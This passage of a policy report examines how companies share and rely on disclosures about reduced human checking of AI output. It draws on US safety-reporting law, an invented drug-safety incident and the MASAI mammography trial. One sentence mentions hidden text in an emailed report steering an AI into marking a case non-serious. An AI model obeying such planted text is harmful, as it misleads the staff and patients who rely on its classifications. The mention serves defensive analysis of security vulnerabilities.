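The company can reduce these risks without hiding the failure by giving the facts and leaving out verdicts such as "premature". Readers lose almost nothing, because they can calculate from the company's 13,000 clean cases that the evidence was too weak. The company should also correct the case with the regulator before telling competitors about it.

An intermediary needs similar precautions, since a plaintiff could subpoena it and obtain several companies' reports at once. A confidentiality agreement can require the intermediary to tell a company about a subpoena so that the company has time to object, though the agreement can't override a court order. The intermediary can also delete raw reports on a fixed schedule, as long as it stops when it learns of a lawsuit to which they're relevant. It has to keep them longer than NASA does, because it has to wait for follow-up letters.

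### Whether existing US protections would help

Three US laws protect people who share safety information. Each has conditions that would exclude most disclosures of oversight levels.

Health care providers have the strongest protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can report errors to a patient safety organisation, a body listed by the US health department that analyses reports from many providers. According to *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, a guide by the law firm Mitchell Williams, a plaintiff can't obtain qualifying material, known as "patient safety work product", by subpoena or discovery or use it as evidence, and courts have held that providers can't waive the privilege. There are narrow exceptions, for example if every provider identified in the material authorises its disclosure.

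A hospital can't make ordinary records secret by sending them, or copies of them, to such an organisation. The U.S. Code excludes medical records, billing information and anything that exists separately from the reporting system from protection. The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008) notes that the original records generally remain available for other reporting duties. In December 2025 the Supreme Court of Kentucky applied the Act in a dispute over an incident report on a patient's fall in hospital and an analysis of the fall's causes. According to Mondaq's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports*, the court distinguished routine regulatory reporting from privileged safety work.

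The Act could protect some of what a hospital would share about AI that reads scans. If its staff analysed a missed tumour for a patient safety organisation and concluded that they had been checking too few scans, that analysis could be privileged. The hospital's written policy of checking 20% of scans would not be, even if the analysis quoted the same figure, because the hospital needs the policy for its daily work. Drug companies, banks and AI suppliers can't use the privilege for their own reports because they are not health care providers.

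Hospitals can now also report such failures to ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, which widened its reporting network in August to include AI errors and near misses (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). A hospital could include in its report how much its staff had been checking the AI's work.

Legal privilege alone doesn't guarantee a useful pool of shared data. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found barriers impeding the national database to which patient safety organisations can contribute. It recommended that the programme clarify the database's cybersecurity protections and the limits on how others may use the data.

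Aviation has a weaker protection that covers companies as well as individuals. In the 1990s, airlines that analysed data from their flight recorders let the FAA look at the results but not take them away, because they feared that the public could then demand them under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress responded with a law in 1996, and FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) announced the rule implementing it, known as Part 193.

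Under Part 193, the FAA can promise to keep safety information confidential if it first makes five findings: the information is provided voluntarily, it relates to safety or security, it helps the FAA do its job, publishing it would discourage people from providing such information, and withholding it is consistent with the FAA's duties. If a court case leads to a subpoena, the FAA asks the company whether it objects and releases the information only if both agree or a court orders it. The underlying statute now also binds third parties that receive the information from the FAA.

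The protection does not cover the same facts if the FAA learns them from another source, and it does not by itself stop the FAA from punishing the company. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also lets the FAA disclose protected information to fix an uncorrected danger or for a criminal investigation.

Some commenters on the FAA's proposed rule to protect safety information argued that it would let the industry hide safety problems. Congress had already noted that the public wasn't getting this information, so protecting it would take nothing away. The FAA also rejected a suggestion to make reporting compulsory, because companies then tend to report only what the rule requires. It considered anonymous reports a poor substitute because its experts can't ask questions or require a correction.

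An airline that uses AI to sort maintenance records could plausibly ask the FAA to protect its oversight level and error rates under Part 193. The protection would cover only what the airline gave the FAA. If it sent the same figures directly to another airline, it would rely mainly on a confidentiality agreement. A drug company cannot use Part 193 and would have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's ordinary exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information when it shares such figures with the FDA.

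Of the three laws, only the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is designed for companies that share information directly with each other. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), it provides exemptions from antitrust and public-records laws and protection from some kinds of liability. Companies also keep privilege and trade-secret protection for what they share.

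A company that discloses which decisions nobody reviews creates a security risk, because it shows people where fraud or tampering is least likely to be noticed. But the Act protects only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and only when companies share them for a cybersecurity purpose. The U.S. Code (2017) defines a cyber threat indicator to include a security vulnerability. A defensive measure detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability.

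If hidden text in an emailed report can make the AI mark the case as non-serious, that is plausibly a security vulnerability, and a temporary rule that staff review every emailed report might be a defensive measure. A level of checking chosen because the AI sometimes misreads discharge letters would be neither, so the Act would not cover most disclosures of oversight levels.

The Act is also temporary. It expired in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). In February Congress renewed it retroactively until 30 September, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. It now runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* says the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend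 it through 2035. But in December some lawmakers feared that the bill might fail for the first time in decades, as Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported. Companies that relied on this law to share information would have had to consider stopping the exchange twice in little more than a year.

For now, then, drug companies and banks would have to protect most of an exchange with contracts and by choosing carefully what to send.

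### One incident in three versions

The table gives three accounts of the invented company's failure with version 2.0: one in full, one de-identified, and one aggregated with other companies' results. They show what readers lose as a report becomes safer to share. All names and details are invented.

| Version | Report |
|---|---|
| Full | On 12 March 2024 Dr Helen Marsh of Leeds reported that her patient R.T., aged 74, had felt faint while taking Examplol. An attached discharge letter recorded two nights in hospital with a slow heart rate. ExampleReader 2.0 did not read the attachment and marked the case non-serious. Staff were checking a random half of reports, and nobody checked this one. Dr Marsh's second letter, on 29 April, revealed the error. |
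| De-identified | A doctor reported that a patient in her seventies had felt faint while taking a heart medicine. An attached discharge letter recorded a hospital admission. ExampleReader 2.0 did not read the attachment and marked the case non-serious. Staff were checking a random half of reports, and nobody checked this one. A second letter revealed the error about seven weeks later. |
| Aggregated | Six companies processed 60,000 reports with ExampleReader 2.0. They know of three serious cases that it marked non-serious. |

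The versions answer different questions:

| Question | Full | De-identified | Aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should another company test? | Attachments | Attachments | Can't tell |
| Did a reviewer miss the error, or did nobody check? | Nobody checked | Nobody checked | Can't tell |
| How long did the error stay hidden? | 48 days | About seven weeks | Can't tell |
| How common are such errors? | Can't tell | Can't tell | At least 5 in 100,000 in these reports |
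| Did the company miss a 15-day deadline? | Yes, by at least 33 days | Yes, but the company is unnamed | Can't tell |
| Could a stranger identify the patient? | Quite possibly | Probably not | No |

For another drug company, the de-identified version is almost as useful as the full one. It omits the original wording, but the company could test for the same fault using an invented report with a discharge letter attached. The aggregated version gives a rough sense of scale, which a single incident can't. Its figure is a minimum because the companies may not have noticed every error. It also leaves out the detail that would lead readers to test attachments. Adding "in one case, the evidence was in an attachment" would mostly fix this at little risk.

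De-identification keeps strangers from identifying the patient, but Dr Marsh would still recognise the case, and so would a lawyer who already had the discharge letter. The company should assume that one of them may eventually read the account, and make sure Dr Marsh hears about the mistake from the company first.

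## Acting on another company's disclosure

Suppose a second drug company, which still checks every report, learns from the invented company's disclosure that staff there now check only 350 of 500 weekly reports. The second company would like to reduce its checking too. It should first compare the two companies' work and list the safeguards that support the lower level of checking. Then it should run its own trial while still checking everything, reduce its checking once, watch the results and report them to the other companies. It should stop if certain findings emerge at any step.

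There appears to be no published example of a company acting on a competitor's disclosed level of human oversight. In the nearest case, researchers in Sweden tested a large reduction in human reading of mammograms for breast-cancer screening and published the details. Screening programmes elsewhere then had to decide how far to rely on the results. Most of these programmes are public services that don't compete, so they probably share failures more readily than drug companies or banks would.

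### The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one radiologist was enough for most women if an AI picked out the images most likely to show cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or double reading without AI.

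In the study by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more.

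| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. This was encouraging but not conclusive, because some cancers that screening finds would never have harmed the patient. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

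Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancer results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI method would pass if the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

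A radiologist still read every image in the trial, and people always made the final decision, so the trial supports reducing the number of radiologists per image from two to one but not removing the remaining radiologist.

### Comparing the two settings

The company should compare the task, inputs, model version and reviewers with its own. Screening programmes outside Sweden could identify some important differences just by reading published descriptions. The British screening ages and intervals below come from LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*.

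| | MASAI | Norway | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages screened | 40 to 74 | 50 to 69 | 50 to 70 |
| Time between screenings | 1.5 to 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| AI | Transpara 1.7 | Transpara 1.7 and 2.1, on past images | Four systems |

The time between screenings affects how much harm an error does. If a reader misses a cancer, a British woman waits three years for her next mammogram, up to twice as long as a Swedish woman. The same error rate could therefore do more harm in Britain.

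In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Norwegian researchers Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 mammograms from their own archive, taken from 2009 to 2018. They already knew which women had turned out to have cancer. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 10.1% of the Norwegian mammograms, compared with 7.2% in MASAI. The Norwegian women were older on average and their clinics used a different X-ray machine, which may explain the difference. A Norwegian programme that copied the Swedish rule from MASAI would have had about 40% more top-scoring mammograms to read twice than it expected.

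The scores also depended on the version. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 87.1% got the top score from version 1.7 and 93.5% from version 2.1. For the 200 interval cancers, the totals were almost identical (90 and 89), but the newer version moved 23 cancers up to the top score and 24 down from it. Under the Swedish rule, those 24 images would lose their second reader, and nobody would notice from the totals. A second reader might not have helped much, since two radiologists had originally judged most of the 24 to be normal.

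Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's final results on version 1.7. Evidence about errors that take a long time to appear will often concern an old version, and a comparison like the Norwegian one is a fairly easy way to judge how much of that evidence still applies to the new one.

Inputs also matter in drug safety. In *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, FDA researchers Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI on two collections of side-effect reports, one of them about vaccines. Llama-4, a general-purpose model, had an F1 score of 0.42 on the general collection and 0.31 on the vaccine reports. A smaller model they trained separately on each collection scored 0.54 and 0.53. This was a pilot study, and people may have labelled the two collections differently. Still, a company whose reports differ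 from its rival's can't assume that the same software will work equally well.

Reviewers are harder to compare from a written disclosure. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 radiologists had read screening images for more than five years. A company whose reviewers are new to the work should not expect one of them to catch as much as one of those radiologists.

The process should stop here if the tasks differ, if an error would do much more harm, or if the company can't find out which model version the other one used. The company can still use the disclosure as a list of errors to test for.

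### Listing the safeguards behind the level

"One reader for 93% of images" describes only part of what MASAI tested. The lower level came with several safeguards:

- Two radiologists read every image with the top score.
- Radiologists read each image before they turned on the AI's marks, although they could see its risk score from the start.
- They had instructions to recall women in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In practice they recalled only 38.9% of these women.
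- A reader could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.
- When the software failed to process an image, which happened 342 times, the woman received ordinary double reading.
- The researchers checked the results of the first 80,000 women for safety. They did not halt the trial, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported, because the AI group's detection rate had not declined.

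The invented drug company's list would include checking every report marked non-serious, sampling the others, planting errors and setting rollback triggers. The second company should stop if it can't reproduce one of these safeguards and hasn't tested a substitute. For example, a clinic with only one radiologist can't refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists unless it arranges help from elsewhere.

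### Running a trial while still checking everything

In a local trial, the company keeps checking every case but records which ones it would have skipped at the lower level. The reviewers should not know which cases these are. The second drug company would still check all 500 of its weekly reports, then count the serious errors in the 150 or so that its rival's rule would have left unchecked. This adds no risk for patients, and the rival's record may let the company run a shorter trial.

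Screening programmes have tested AI in stages. Norwegian researchers began with past mammograms. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) examined different ways of using AI on 122,969 of them. Testing on past mammograms takes less work because the outcomes are already known, but it can't measure how radiologists behave when they see the AI's score.

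ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, added AI as a third reader alongside the usual two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that a high enough AI score sent a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists. A company could use the same design to estimate the effect of a lower level of human oversight before moving to it.

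The UK has been especially cautious. Researchers there tested four AI systems for accuracy. They also ran the GEMINI study, which addressed several gaps in the evidence that the UK National Screening Committee had identified, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The health service has now begun inviting women to EDITH, a randomised trial due to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It will test whether one specialist is enough for most images, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, includes an accuracy study that accounts for age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status. MASAI did not record ethnicity, so its results could not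 show whether the AI worked equally well for every ethnic group.

Other programmes moved sooner. Several in Sweden and Denmark have adopted AI, largely because they are short of radiologists, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Many Swedish regions had already started using AI when Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced MASAI's final results. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said there that it was "a rather low bar to get started", because a programme mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. That is true of installing the software, but finding out whether it is safe in a different population takes much longer.

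Early adopters have had good results so far. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while reading fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These gains make the Swedish result more likely to hold in other countries, but higher detection does not establish whether interval cancers stay as rare.

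The UK's caution delays a potentially large saving in mammogram readings. About 1.9 million British women attend screening each year, according to LBC. If each mammogram now gets two readings and AI saved 44% of them, as in Sweden, the programme would save about 1.7 million readings a year. Whether more evidence is worth the delay depends on how much British screening differs from Swedish screening, and Britain's three-year wait between mammograms is a good reason for caution.

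A company can make a similar mistake by testing only the software. Wu and colleagues point out that an AI's summary of a side-effect report can read well but leave out an important medical detail. They recommend also testing how the AI affects reviewers' decisions in their actual work. If the cases the company would have skipped contain more serious errors than its limit allows, or if its reviewers miss more than its rival's do, the company should keep checking every case.

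### Stepping down once, watching and reporting back

If the trial goes well, the company can reduce its checking once, and only to the level it tested. It should keep some work at the old level for comparison. EDITH will assign whole clinic days to one method or the other, and a drug company could do the same with working days. If a partner's new form then causes more errors, they will appear on both kinds of day, and the company won't blame them on the reduced checking. If a rollback trigger fires, the process stops at this step.

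The company has to keep monitoring long enough for the slowest serious errors to appear. MASAI's researchers recruited the last women in December 2022 and published the interval cancer results just over three years later. The company should also track different kinds of error separately. Screening with AI in MASAI found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, but a programme that tracked only the total would miss it and have no reason to investigate. If the vendor replaces the model during this period, the company should stop and repeat the comparison.

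Finally, the company should report what happened, even if it stopped early or got a bad result, although its lawyers may limit what it can include. If it stopped at the comparison stage because its model version gave very different scores, that is useful to everyone else with the same version.

### How copying goes wrong

A company can copy another's reduced level of oversight without copying the safeguards. A manager who remembers only that Sweden moved to one reader might also drop the second reading of top-scoring images. This would save just 3,800 readings, 6% of the AI group's total. But in Norway, 87% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had the top score from the same version of the AI, so the programme would lose its second reader on the images with most of the cancers. A typical sign of this mistake is a plan that gives the share of cases to check but not what happens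 to high-risk cases or those the AI can't process.

Companies can also go beyond using the lowest published level as a target and undercut each new level as it is published. Suppose one company shows that checking 70% of its cases is safe. Another cites it and checks 60%, and a third cites them both and checks 50%. The third seems to have two precedents, but only the first company collected evidence, and that evidence was for checking 70%.

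In screening, the next reduction would be to have no radiologist read low-risk images. In the Norwegian archive, the AI version used in MASAI gave scores of 1 to 7 to images from 32 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found. If no one had read those images, screening would have missed all 32 cancers, or 10 with the newer version. Two warning signs in a proposal are a level of human oversight lower than any the cited evidence covers, and a comparison of that level with competitors' levels instead of the company's own error limit.

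When reviewers lose skill, it is harder to notice because it does no harm while the AI works well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

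MASAI could easily have missed such a loss, because its radiologists still read without AI in about half of their sessions. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. A programme that uses AI for everyone has no such sessions unless it schedules them. Reading the images of women who refuse AI would provide little practice. University of Warwick (2026) tells women invited to EDITH that two experts will read their images without AI if they opt out in time, but in MASAI only 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part.

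Rollback also requires enough staff. A programme that has cut its readings by 44% would have to increase them by 79% to return to double reading. The Royal College of Radiologists told LBC that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. If the health service uses AI instead of replacing them, it may be unable to return to double reading. Signs that rollback may no longer be possible include a catch rate that falls when reviewers work without AI and a staffing plan with too few people for full checking. Regular sessions without AI would both maintain and measure reviewers' skill.

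Finally, companies that use the same underlying model can all fail at once. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that changes to shared models can affect many firms, "with impacts that may not be visible within any one firm". Disclosures can increase this risk if they lead all companies to choose the model with the best published record and reduce checking at about the same time.

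Rollback plans that look sound individually can also fail when several companies need them at once. Suppose six drug companies each plan to hire reviewers from the same contractor if they have to return to full checking. If each company had 150 extra reports to check a week, at 20 minutes per report, it would need 50 hours of help. A contractor with four spare full-time reviewers could supply any three of the companies in the same week, but not all six.

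The main sign of a shared fault is that similar errors appear at several companies soon after an update. A vendor, regulator or trusted intermediary is more likely to see this than any one company. The vendor can limit the damage by updating customers in groups. Each company can also have people process a random sample without seeing the AI's output. EDITH will use four AI systems, so a fault in one is less likely to affect every site.

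### What a regulator or auditor should ask

A company can use another company's experience to support a decision to check less, but it remains responsible for that decision. Unlike the company that wrote the disclosure, it could choose its medicines, train its staff, monitor its results and stop the reduction.

The Dutch data protection regulator has already rejected a similar attempt to shift responsibility. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch tax authority system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The regulator dismissed this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. A company would find it even harder to shift responsibility to a competitor whose disclosure it had relied on.

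Reed and colleagues think that regulation places too much of the risk on companies that use AI. They want regulators to hold suppliers to account too, while keeping those companies mainly responsible. A competitor that shares its experience is not a supplier, so this proposal would not make it accountable.

Reading a disclosure can increase a company's responsibility. Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply, Article 26 will require a company to suspend a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system may pose a risk. A company that has read about an AI that missed hospital admissions mentioned in attachments can't easily claim it had no reason to check its own system. Some lawyers may therefore prefer that their clients not read disclosures. Regulators could counter this by giving credit to companies that look for warnings and act on them.

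An auditor could ask a company that cites others' experience these questions:

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Whose experience are you relying on, and with which model version? | "Everyone in the industry does this." |
| How does your work differ from theirs? | "It doesn't." |
| Which of their safeguards did you leave out, and why? | The company knows only the percentage they check. |
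| What errors did you find in cases you would have skipped? | The company has only the vendor's test results. |
| Who tried this level and failed? | Nobody looked. |
| Who would do the work if you returned to full checking tomorrow? | The company names people who have left. |
| What if the model fails at every company that uses it? | "The vendor would deal with that." |
| Who approved the reduction, and would they have approved it on your own evidence alone? | Nobody can say. |

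The company may reasonably answer no to the second half of the last question. The main reason to share is that a company's own evidence may be too thin without the other's. But if the company answers no, the auditor should look more closely at whether the two companies are alike.

A regulator can also compare which disclosures different companies cite. If ten companies rely on the same disclosure, it is still one company's evidence. The regulator can ask the company that made the disclosure whether its lower level of human oversight still works and, if it has gone back to full checking, make sure the ten companies find out.
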